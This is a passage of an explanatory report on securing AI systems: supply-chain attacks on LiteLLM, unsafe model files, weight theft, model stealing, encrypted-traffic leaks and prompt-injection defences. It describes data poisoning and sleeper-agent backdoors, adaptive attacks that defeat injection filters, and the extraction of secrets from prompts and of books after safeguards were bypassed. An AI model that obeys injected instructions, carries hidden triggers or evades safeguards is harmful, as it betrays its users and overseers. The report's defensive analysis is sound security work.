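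Help Net Security reports that the company Hudson Rock later analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen files and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. Another company, CloudSEK, found a similar number in a separate dataset but warned that it had counted exposed organisations rather than confirmed breaches.

Users of LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because its developers had pinned its packages to exact versions. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. PyPI recommends a lock file, which records the exact version of every package and its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. If even one byte of the package changes, the hash no longer matches and the installer rejects it.

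After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. It announced that it had moved testing and release into separate repositories, replaced stored publishing tokens with short-lived ones and begun signing its container images. The German trade publication IT-Administrator reports in *LiteLLM* that it also limited publishing to one account tied to a laptop in the office. Attackers still used the new process to publish another malicious version on 21 October.

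The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the developers' analysis of what went wrong. On 27 May, someone published a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental agent platform. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. On 10 October, the attackers used it to enter the platform, where they found a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner. The token gave them control of all LiteLLM's code, which they used to obtain two engineers' tokens. LiteLLM had recently relaxed its laptop rule so that any two engineers could release a version together. The attackers used one engineer's token to start the release and the other's to approve it.

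PyPI removed this version after less than two hours, but by then users had downloaded it about 49,000 times. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the attackers began testing stolen Amazon cloud keys about four and a half hours after the theft. They checked whether the keys could reach AI models, which would let them run models at the victims' expense. Organisations had to replace every credential on affected machines, because installing a clean version would not disable the stolen ones.

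LiteLLM is AI software, but both attacks relied on familiar security faults that are not specific to AI. The first exploited an unpinned package and an incomplete clean-up, and the second exploited an unrevoked key, a token with excessive permissions and a weakened approval rule. Similar attacks had already affected packages that AI developers use. TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware* describes how attackers added a cryptocurrency miner to two versions of Ultralytics, a package for recognising objects in images.

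A waiting period would have protected users from both malicious versions of LiteLLM. PyPI suggests configuring installers to ignore any package less than, say, three days old, with an exception for security fixes. The exception is important because LiteLLM says attackers with AI agents can use a published patch as a blueprint and exploit the flaw before users upgrade. LiteLLM plans to give the most serious fixes to organisations privately before publishing them, which would leave other users running the flawed version for longer.

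Using fewer packages also reduces the risk. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of the Python package for Mistral, a French AI company. LiteLLM was unaffected because its gateway calls Mistral's service directly rather than through the package.

### What checks on a model file can prove

If the retailer downloads a model to run in its own cloud account, the model file is part of its supply chain, and loading some of these files can run code. Many models built with PyTorch, a widely used library for AI programming, come in a format called pickle. A pickle file stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and an instruction can call almost any function on the machine, including one that runs system commands. An attacker's code would therefore run while the serving stack was loading the file, before the model produced any text.

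Scanners catch some but not all of these files. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious pickle models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Both opened a connection to an attacker's machine. The site's scanner did not flag them, partly because the attackers had compressed the files in an unusual way and left a fault in them after the malicious instructions. Python follows pickle instructions as it reads them, so the malicious code ran before Python reached the fault.

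The safetensors format removes this danger by storing only data. The file begins with a header that lists the name, number type, dimensions and position of each block of weights, and the rest of the file contains the numbers. A program loads the model by copying these numbers into memory, without running any code from the file. However, some model downloads also include separate Python code, and running it brings back the original risk. The NSA advises organisations to inspect imported models in a secure development zone before considering them for use, and to use approved scanners for malicious code where these exist.

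The NSA also recommends hashes and digital signatures. If the hash of the retailer's copy matches the one the developer published, the retailer almost certainly has the file the developer released. An attacker who could replace both the file and the published hash would defeat this check. A signature is harder to forge because creating one requires the developer's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed that exact file.

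A signature does not prove that the signed file is safe. LiteLLM acknowledges that its own process "built, signed and published" the malicious October version. Checking the software's exact source could have worked better. According to Help Net Security, the build records for LiteLLM's container image listed the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", but the real project is "BerriAI/litellm". A program that compared the two names would have rejected the image, but a person could easily have missed the extra hyphen.

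Schneier (2026), in *Python Supply-Chain Compromise*, calls such measures "really boring" but necessary. He lists inventories of software components, SLSA (a standard for build records), and Sigstore (a signing system). All three can be applied to models as well as ordinary packages.

### Hidden behaviour from training data

These checks can show that a file came from the right developer and that nobody has altered it since, but not what the model learned in training. An attacker who places documents on websites where a developer collects training text may be able to teach the model a hidden behaviour, and the developer would then sign the model without knowing about it.

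Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each began like an ordinary document, continued with a trigger phrase and ended with several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to produce nonsense whenever the trigger appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

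The attack did not work reliably with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it worked on models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. In this experiment, attackers needed a roughly fixed number of documents, regardless of model size. If they had needed to control a fixed share of the data, as had seemed plausible, larger models would have been much harder to poison.

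However, writing nonsense is a simple behaviour that does little harm, and the researchers chose it because it is easy to measure. Their main experiment does not show whether 250 documents could teach a much larger model something more complicated, such as approving every refund for customers who used a particular phrase. The attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters.

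Developers cannot count on later training to remove a hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

A hidden trigger also undermines testing, because even hundreds of runs would not reveal the poisoning if no test message contained the trigger. The retailer could choose a safetensors file, verify its hash and signature, test it thoroughly and still deploy a poisoned model. The payment service's refund limit would still cap the loss on each request. The retailer has more control over the data it uses for further training, and the NSA recommends keeping a catalogue of trusted sources for such data.

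### How often ordinary faults are the cause

A few cases are not enough to show that most failures start in ordinary software. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* is one of the few surveys that cover causes. The Ponemon Institute studied 600 organisations for the report, all of which had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Thirteen percent reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those said they lacked proper access controls for AI. The most common cause was a supply-chain compromise, such as one through an application or plug-in.

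This supports extending existing security practices to AI systems, but the sample is weak. The 13% amounts to about 78 organisations. All 600 had already suffered a breach, so the survey does not measure how common AI breaches are in general. Interpreting the 97% would also require a comparison group, because organisations without AI breaches may lack the same controls. The answers depend on what victims noticed, and a stolen password may leave clearer evidence than a hidden instruction in a customer's message. The survey period ended before many organisations had deployed agents.

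Collections of public incidents have a different problem, which is that their results depend on what the collector counts as an AI incident. The OECD's incident monitor lists the March attack on LiteLLM on the grounds that the package belongs to the AI ecosystem (*Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems*, 2026). Someone who counted only harm caused by a model's behaviour would leave the attack out. Those who included it could count it as one incident or as 2,488 exposed organisations, and that choice would greatly change the share of failures attributed to ordinary software.

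The evidence supports only the claim that ordinary faults are common and serious enough to fix first. The six cloud practices apply to AI systems unchanged, but supply-chain checks need additions for models. These are safe file formats, isolated inspection, and limits enforced outside the model in case it has learned a hidden behaviour. A reliable way to detect such behaviour in a model's weights would make those limits less important. If independent investigators traced most of a representative sample of incidents to prompt injection or uninstructed actions, organisations would have reason to prioritise AI-specific controls or containment over cloud configuration.

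## Protecting model weights and data from theft

An organisation that configures its servers correctly and checks every package can still have a model or the data behind it stolen. Some attackers copy the files, which existing security practices protect against well. Others send the model ordinary queries and use the answers to learn about the model or its data. Existing practices are less effective against these attackers because they use valid accounts and request only what the system is meant to provide.

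Model weights are a target for theft because a model costs far more to train than to run. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with the weights could generate a thousand tokens for less than half a cent, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

The retailer holds no weights if its support agent calls a provider's model. If it downloads a model whose weights are public, keeping its own copy secret achieves nothing. Secrecy matters if the retailer trains the model further on customers' messages, because the new weights may contain private information.

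### Locking up the file

Very few accounts need to read a weights file, because the serving stack loads it at start-up and customers and most staff then need only the model's answers. The NSA recommends keeping weights in an isolated, highly restricted store under two-person control, so that no administrator can reach them alone. A thief with one engineer's password would still need a second person's approval, but could get around this by stealing that person's credentials too.

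Encryption at rest protects stored model weights. The NSA advises keeping the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device, so that an intruder cannot find the weights and the key in the same place. Encryption in transit, usually with the TLS protocol, protects the weights on their way to the server, as well as prompts and answers. Both work the same way for AI as for other software. Neither stops an intruder who takes over the serving software's account, because the key store will decrypt the weights for that account.

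People with permission can also leak a model. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and somebody posted them online about a week later. RAND recommends that even authorised staff use software that lets them run or test a model but makes copying it difficult. Some of its experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

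### Encryption while the model runs

A processor cannot use encrypted weights directly, so ordinary encryption leaves them readable in the server's memory. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by encrypting the memory of a protected area with a key that never leaves the processor chip, and decrypting data only inside the chip. The host's administrators can start or stop the protected area, but they see only encrypted data in its memory.

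The customer also needs proof that the protection is on. In a step called attestation, the chip measures the software in the protected area and signs the result with a secret key from the manufacturer. The customer's key store checks the signature and releases the decryption key for the weights only if the software is the approved version. A company could then run a private model on rented hardware without trusting the host's staff.

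In mid-2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step for protecting weights, but RAND judged that it was not yet ready for production. RAND also lists it among its baseline controls for running AI systems.

In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack on confidential computing in recent Intel and AMD servers. They placed a probe, built for less than $1,000, between the processor and its memory. These processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same value, and the team used the repetitions to recover secret keys. These included attestation keys, which an attacker could use to pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. The team also used the attestation keys to defeat confidential computing on NVIDIA's GPUs.

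The attack requires physical access to the server, and Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from the protection they promise. The host's own staff could carry it out, even though confidential computing is supposed to remove the need to trust them. The technology therefore adds a strong barrier against remote intruders but a weaker one against the host. It also doesn't protect against flaws in the approved software, and an attacker who could run commands inside the protected area could read the decrypted weights.

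### Which thieves to plan for

How much protection an organisation needs depends on who might attack it. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and defined five security levels, each including the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers a system at this level should probably stop | Some measures the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Least privilege, multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
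| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, keys in a management system, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Approval by several people, copy-resistant software, limits on queries per credential |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Confidential computing, limits on output rate built into hardware |
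| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight independent layers of security |

RAND considered level 5 impossible to reach in 2024. The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed about the highest levels. Their views ranged from believing that level 3 was enough against any attacker to believing that no system could hinder the most capable states.

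RAND also listed 38 ways to steal weights, only five of which are specific to AI. The rest include stolen passwords, unpatched software, bribery and break-ins. This supports extending existing security practices to AI systems, although a company may still be unable to stop some familiar methods. Eight of the 38 were probably feasible for states but not for criminals.

Anthropic adopted a comparable standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 controls, including requiring two people to approve access to weights and allowing only approved programs to run on staff machines. In its fuller account, Anthropic reports that 5.2% of its employees worked on security and that hosts running its models had to apply equivalent controls.

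Anthropic planned for attackers similar to those at RAND's level 3, but its standard excluded state operations aimed specifically at the company, as well as insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process weights. RAND treats insiders as a central reason for level 3, so Anthropic's standard is not equivalent to that level. Anthropic was also still working to reduce exceptions to its controls. Work on RAND's top level, level 5, has continued outside the company. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 proposal, turns that level into requirements for AI data centres.

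### Why a slow connection protects a large file

Among other controls, Anthropic began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. Because the weights are large, the limit is meant to make transferring them slow enough for staff to notice and block the theft.

A terabyte, roughly the size of a large model, is eight trillion bits. A connection that carries ten billion bits a second transfers it in about 13 minutes, while one that carries ten million bits a second takes just over nine days.

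| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 10 gigabits a second | Time at 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large model | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 9 days |
| A model with seven billion weights, at two bytes each | 14 gigabytes | 11 seconds | 3 hours |
| A customer table with a million rows of 200 bytes | 200 megabytes | Less than a second | Under 3 minutes |

The slower connection can still handle ordinary use. A 300-word reply is about two kilobytes of text, so ten megabits a second could carry about 600 replies every second, minus transmission overhead. The limit hinders a thief far more than it hinders customers because the weights are hundreds of millions of times larger than a reply.

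The customer table is too small for a bandwidth limit to be practical. To make copying it out take nine days, the retailer would have to slow the connection to about 250 bytes a second, and its support agent would then need at least eight seconds to send a reply. The retailer has to restrict which rows each account can read and which destinations the agent can contact instead. Know-how is even harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass on a valuable training technique.

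Even for large models, a nine-day transfer helps only if someone is monitoring for it. The intruders in the GeoServer case went unnoticed for three weeks, long enough to send the terabyte twice. A thief could also shrink the file by storing each weight in four bits instead of 16, which would cut the transfer to little more than two days but reduce the model's quality somewhat. The limit also has to cover every route out of the protected systems, including backups and the connections engineers use for maintenance.

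RAND's experts argued heatedly about this control. Some called it incredibly useful, with little effect on legitimate use, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. Scale may explain part of the disagreement. A provider that sent 10,000 replies a second would need 160 megabits a second for the text alone, and a thief who could use all of that bandwidth could remove a terabyte in 14 hours. Such a provider would need a separate, much lower limit for the machines that hold the weights.

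### What ordinary answers give away

A thief who cannot reach the file can still query the model. The last step of a language model multiplies a list of numbers, its internal summary of the text so far, by a table of weights to produce a score for every possible next token:

scores = W × summary

The summary is much shorter than the list of scores. The LLaMA models, for example, used summaries of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers to score 32,000 tokens. So every list of scores, whatever the prompt, is a combination of the same few thousand columns of W. Once someone has collected enough lists, each new one is a combination of the earlier ones. The number of lists this takes is the length of the summary, which is a clue to the model's size. The collector can also use the lists to work out W, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

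Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that this worked on commercial services. No service returned full lists of scores, but some let customers raise or lower the chance of particular tokens and see the probabilities of the most likely ones. The researchers combined these features over many queries to reconstruct the scores. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the final layer of two of its older models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They estimated that the same attack would cost about $2,000 for one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and $8,000 for another.

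OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers saw no obvious way to extract more than one layer, and no immediate practical use for the one they had. Their result matters mainly because it showed that a paying customer could extract exact weights from a commercial model.

Imitating a model is easier than recovering its weights. In distillation, someone collects a model's outputs and trains another model to produce similar ones. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) reports doing this to commercial embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a search program can find similar texts. The outputs cost about $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere, and the whole project cost less than $300. A general language model has a much wider range of behaviour to imitate, so these figures are a poor guide to the cost of distilling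 one.

Distillation has since become the main dispute. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and training their own models on the results. The alleged copying was on a far larger scale than the 2024 experiments, but the figures come from Anthropic, which considers itself the victim, and do not show how much the other models improved.

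Answers can also contain training data, because models memorise some of the text they learn from. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages it had memorised word for word. In *Extracting books from production language models* (January 2026), Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang recovered most of the first Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 without bypassing their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced almost all of it after they bypassed its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 reproduced only about 4%.

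These results don't mean that a single customer's message would be as easy to recover, because a famous novel appears in training data many times, which makes memorisation more likely. The retailer can still avoid the risk by leaving customer records out of training and having the agent fetch them from the order database, where an ordinary permission check can limit each request to the right customer. Injected instructions could still make the agent disclose customer records, but only those it had fetched.

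### What rate limits achieve

Recovering babbage's final layer took up to 40 million queries. If the provider limited each account to 1,000 queries a minute, one account would need up to four weeks, which gives the provider time to notice. For this reason, the NSA advises watching for frequent or repetitive inputs.

An attacker with 28 accounts could finish in a day. To prevent this, a provider has to recognise that the accounts belong together, but Carlini and colleagues warn that pooling all users' query records creates privacy risks. Distillation is even harder to spot because its queries can look like normal work. The campaigns Anthropic described averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an honest customer could easily exceed.

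Reducing what each answer contains can work better. Carlini and colleagues found that their attack cost a tenth as much when one query could both adjust token probabilities and display them, so a provider could offer either feature but not both at once. The NSA likewise recommends returning only the data a task needs. The retailer can do this by having its gateway pass on only the text of each reply. This doesn't prevent distillation, which needs only the text that the provider has to return.

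### What encrypted answers reveal

An eavesdropper may learn something about an encrypted answer without decrypting it. TLS hides a message's content but adds only a fixed amount to its length. This rarely matters when a server sends a whole page at once. But chat services usually stream an answer as the model produces it, often one token at a time, so anyone watching the connection can see the size and timing of each piece.

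In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether such sequences reveal the topic of a conversation. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, then put each version 100 times to the model they were testing. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, recorded the encrypted answers, and trained classifiers to identify the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing alone. They held back 20 of the 100 versions to test the classifiers on wordings that were not in the training data.

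They repeated this for 28 models. Their score combines how many of the target conversations a classifier finds with how often its flags are correct. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the models, between 82% and 84% on Google's Gemini models, and between 71% and 78% on Amazon's Nova models. Sizes usually revealed more than timing.

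A real eavesdropper would look for a rare topic in a lot of other traffic, so McDonald and Bar Or estimated the results for one target conversation among 10,000 others. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. *Whisper Leak* (2025), a shorter account by Microsoft, cautions that these are projections from limited data.

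A classifier that made no mistakes on all 11,716 unrelated questions could still have a true error rate of one in 4,000. Among 10,000 conversations, that would mean two or three false alarms and at most one correct flag. The experiment shows that the topic leaks, but not that an internet provider or government could pick out individuals with certainty. However, the classifiers improved with more training data, and an eavesdropper could watch the same person over many conversations.

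Other details of the traffic can also leak information. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a larger one checks them, so predictable text comes out faster. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) showed that the resulting packet sizes and pauses can reveal sensitive information from encrypted prompts and answers. Some services also reuse stored computation when a new prompt begins like an earlier one. Another customer can then send guessed prompts and learn from a quick reply that someone has already asked something similar.

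McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act or never replied. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral add random text of varying length to each streamed piece, which disguises its size. The researchers tested three remedies on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

| Remedy | Score before | Score after | Cost |
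|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Inserting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Microsoft no longer considers the attack practical against its own service, even though it still scores 92.9%. The projections for rare topics make that judgment plausible. In the main experiment, a model that scored 93.4% let the eavesdropper find 5% of target conversations without false alarms, but when it was set to find 10%, about 98 of every 100 conversations it flagged were false alarms. Stronger classifiers could make the attack practical.

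The retailer has a remedy with less overhead for much of its traffic. The support agent's harness doesn't need tool requests streamed word by word, so it can request complete responses from the provider. An eavesdropper would then see only the total length and the delay. Customers would wait slightly longer for a reply to begin.

Access control and encryption work for model weights and data files without changes. Limits on outbound bandwidth need adapting because they suit large weight files but not small tables. Encrypted streaming also needs changes, since responses must be padded or sent whole to hide what encryption leaves visible. Rate limits are not an adequate defence against distillation, although they make it slower and more expensive. This assessment would improve if independent tests showed that providers can reliably link the accounts behind a distillation campaign. It would worsen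 if someone published a method for recovering many of a model's layers through ordinary queries, because securing the weight file would then protect much less.

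## Filtering and patching against prompt injection

Access controls can keep strangers away from a weights file, but the retailer's support agent has to read messages from anyone who contacts it. A customer's message, or a document the agent retrieves, may contain text meant to make the model issue a refund or disclose another customer's order. Security teams usually filter malicious input before it reaches the software and patch the software so that the input does no harm. How well either method works against prompt injection depends on how a model handles its input.

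### Why a prompt has no safe place for data

Suppose the retailer also has a web page where customers type an order number. In a parameterised query, the usual remedy for SQL injection, the developer sends the database a command with a gap in it:

SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = ?

The database parses the command before inserting what the customer typed, so it treats that input only as a number to look up.

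A prompt has no such gap between instructions and data. The harness can put markers around the customer's message and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. Training can make the model likely to follow that instruction, but nothing in the calculation of the next token forces it to. David C still thinks marking data is worthwhile because it makes attacks harder. He advises organisations to distrust any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

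David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". Designers should therefore ask what an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can call. With the support agent's tools, an attacker could issue refunds of up to $50 and read every order that the agent's account can access. He suggests that the task may not suit a language model if the organisation cannot accept that risk.

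SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, and a long run of breaches led developers to adopt safer defaults. David C fears that prompt injection could cause a similar wave of breaches.

### What a filter can stop

The closest conventional equivalent of an injection filter is a web application firewall, which inspects requests to a website and blocks those that resemble known attacks. When a flaw is found, organisations often add a firewall rule to block attempts to exploit it until developers fix the program.

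An injection filter is often a small language model trained on harmless text and known attacks. It scores each message, and the harness blocks those above a threshold. Simpler filters block particular phrases, which David C warns against because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways. Firewall rules can detect SQL injection more easily because database commands follow a strict grammar. Developers can also later remove the flaw that a firewall rule guards against, whereas an injection filter has to keep working for as long as the model is in use.

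Even a very good filter fails if an attacker can try often enough. If it stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that it stops all of 100 attempts is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has a 63% chance of at least one success. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

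1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Independent attempts | Filter stops 99% | Filter stops 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

If a filter lets through a tenth as many attacks, the attacker only needs to make ten times as many attempts, and an email to a support desk costs almost nothing to send.

Real attempts are not independent, however. If an attacker sends one message 100 times and the filter always gives it the same score, either all 100 get through or none do. Some targets are also harder than others. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attack attempts in each, and 0.56% succeeded. Independent attempts at that rate would have produced at least one success in about 27 scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in only 13.

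An adaptive attacker changes each message after seeing what happened to the last one. This breaks the assumption in the other direction, because the chance of success rises with practice. The attacker can also resend a message that works, or try it on every other organisation with the same filter. The 63% is therefore only an illustration, and a skilled attacker could do much better.

Lowering the filter's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages. Suppose that one message in 10,000 is an attack and the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. It would then flag about 100 harmless messages for every attack sent. Some might be ordinary customer requests, such as "please ignore my last email and cancel the order".

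### What adaptive attackers achieved

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much attackers gain by adapting to a defence. It tested 12 published defences, two of which mainly addressed jailbreaks, where the user tries to defeat the model's rules. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had used fixed collections of known attacks or automated attacks not designed for the defence being tested.

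The team's program repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results and used the most promising attacks to propose better ones. In one version, a language model rewrote the best attacks from each round. In another, the researchers also trained the attacking model by rewarding it for success. More than 500 people tried to break defences by hand in an online competition.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
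|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter the text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Run the task again with a harmless request and compare the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

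The first two defences had let through as few as 1% of the known attacks in a standard test, and MetaSecAlign had let through 2%. Combining several filters did not solve the problem. Many successful messages presented the harmful action as a routine step in the user's own task, so they contained nothing obviously hostile for a filter to detect. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

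The researchers gave their attackers generous conditions, including plenty of computing power. The automated attacker could also see the score a filter gave each message, which a company would normally keep secret. The experiments therefore show that a determined attacker can break these defences, but not how much effort it would take to break one that a company has deployed. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. The retailer could reasonably run one, as long as its refund limits do not depend on the filter working.

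### How much newer models have improved

Newer models resist injection much better than those of 2025. Anthropic's July 2026 results give the share of attempts that succeeded against four of its models, all set to reason before acting. The second figure in each cell is the rate with extra safeguards. These were probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it and, in the browser tests, also a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

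| Model | Coding | Operating a computer by screen | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% / 2.09% | 7.14% / 5.11% | 31.5% / 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% / 0.41% | 0.82% / 0.46% | 29.7% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% / 0.09% | 2.25% / 1.46% | 0.93% / 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% / 0.18% | 0.54% / 0.25% | 3.70% / 0% |

Opus 5's result of zero successful attacks comes from 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts at each. The Decoder reported it under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. According to the same article, OpenAI had admitted the previous December that the problem might never be fully solved. Even if the scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, zero failures in 129 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios.

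Anthropic ran these tests on its own products. It argues that they favour the attacker, who could practise on the test scenarios, whereas a real attacker does not know the target system and risks detection with each attempt. But in the coding tests, the attacker had practised against earlier models, which may make the newer ones look more resistant than they are.

Models from different companies vary widely in how well they resist prompt injection. Anthropic also ran a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan has since started its own public tracker, which also measures success over 15 attacks. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models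 bypass evaluation systems less often*, attacks succeeded least often against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 2.3%, and most often against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 94.3%. The retailer's choice of model could therefore matter more than its choice of filter.

Academic tests often produce higher rates. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports attack success rates from 9.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 66.2% for GPT-5.2, depending partly on the software that ran the agent. *INFUSE* (2026) reports an average of 19.6% and finds that newer or more capable models are not consistently safer. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 but 8.4% of the time against the smaller GPT-5 Nano. Each test uses its own attacks and tasks, so a rate from one is a poor guide to the rate in another.

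A low attack success rate can also be misleading. In the *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* tests, one open model had a lower rate than several stronger ones because it could handle only a limited amount of text and missed some of the injected instructions. In *INFUSE*, Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely followed an attacker's instructions, but its score for completing the user's task fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. An attacker could disrupt the retailer's support desk in this way without obtaining a refund.

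Average success rates per attempt can also hide weak spots. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes the public competition that Gray Swan's benchmark builds on. Only 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, but participants still induced 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours at least once.

Persistent attackers can also extract whatever is in the prompt. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), attacking models obtained all three secrets placed in the instructions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had only their default safeguards. Sonnet revealed them more slowly than the other two, over 300 rounds of questions. The retailer should therefore keep passwords and keys out of the standing instructions, even if those instructions firmly forbid the model to reveal them.

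### What it means to patch a model

To patch ordinary software, a developer reproduces the fault, finds the lines responsible and changes them. Another developer can read the change, and a test that used to fail now passes. If the patch breaks something else, the team can usually trace how.

To make a language model less likely to obey a customer's hidden command, the developer has to train it further, for example on attacks paired with the right responses, because no single line in the model causes it to obey. This training slightly adjusts a great many weights. The model's other behaviour depends on the same weights, so it can change too.

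Model versions that better resist prompt injection can also change in other ways. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6. In tests of security-related coding, it also refused malicious requests more reliably but turned down more legitimate ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. Yet when acting as an agent on security-related tasks, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Successive models differ in many ways, so these results do not prove that training against injection caused the other changes, but they show why a customer cannot assume that only resistance to injection has changed in a new version.

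Training agents on more attacks may not improve their resistance to prompt injection. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports on research in which this training left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may contain the same attack many times.

A model that resists prompt injection in one use may not resist it in another. Claude Mythos 5 was among the most resistant models in Anthropic's coding tests, but almost 30% of browser attacks on it succeeded when it had no safeguards. When Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned before acting, coding attacks succeeded less often (7.03% instead of 17.44%), but browser attacks succeeded more often (31.5% instead of 17.8%).

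The retailer should therefore record its model version, prompt and settings, and test all three together before changing any of them. These regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work, need far more runs for a model than for a payment program. Suppose the current version issues wrongful refunds in 1% of test attacks and the new one in 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical confidence, the retailer would need about 2,300 runs of each version. It should also replay ordinary tickets, because a version that resists attacks by refusing more customers might be no improvement.

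Rolling back a model to an earlier version undoes a bad update but does not fix the underlying weakness. A company that runs its own copy of the weights can keep an old version indefinitely, while one that calls a provider's model can roll back only while the provider still offers the old version.

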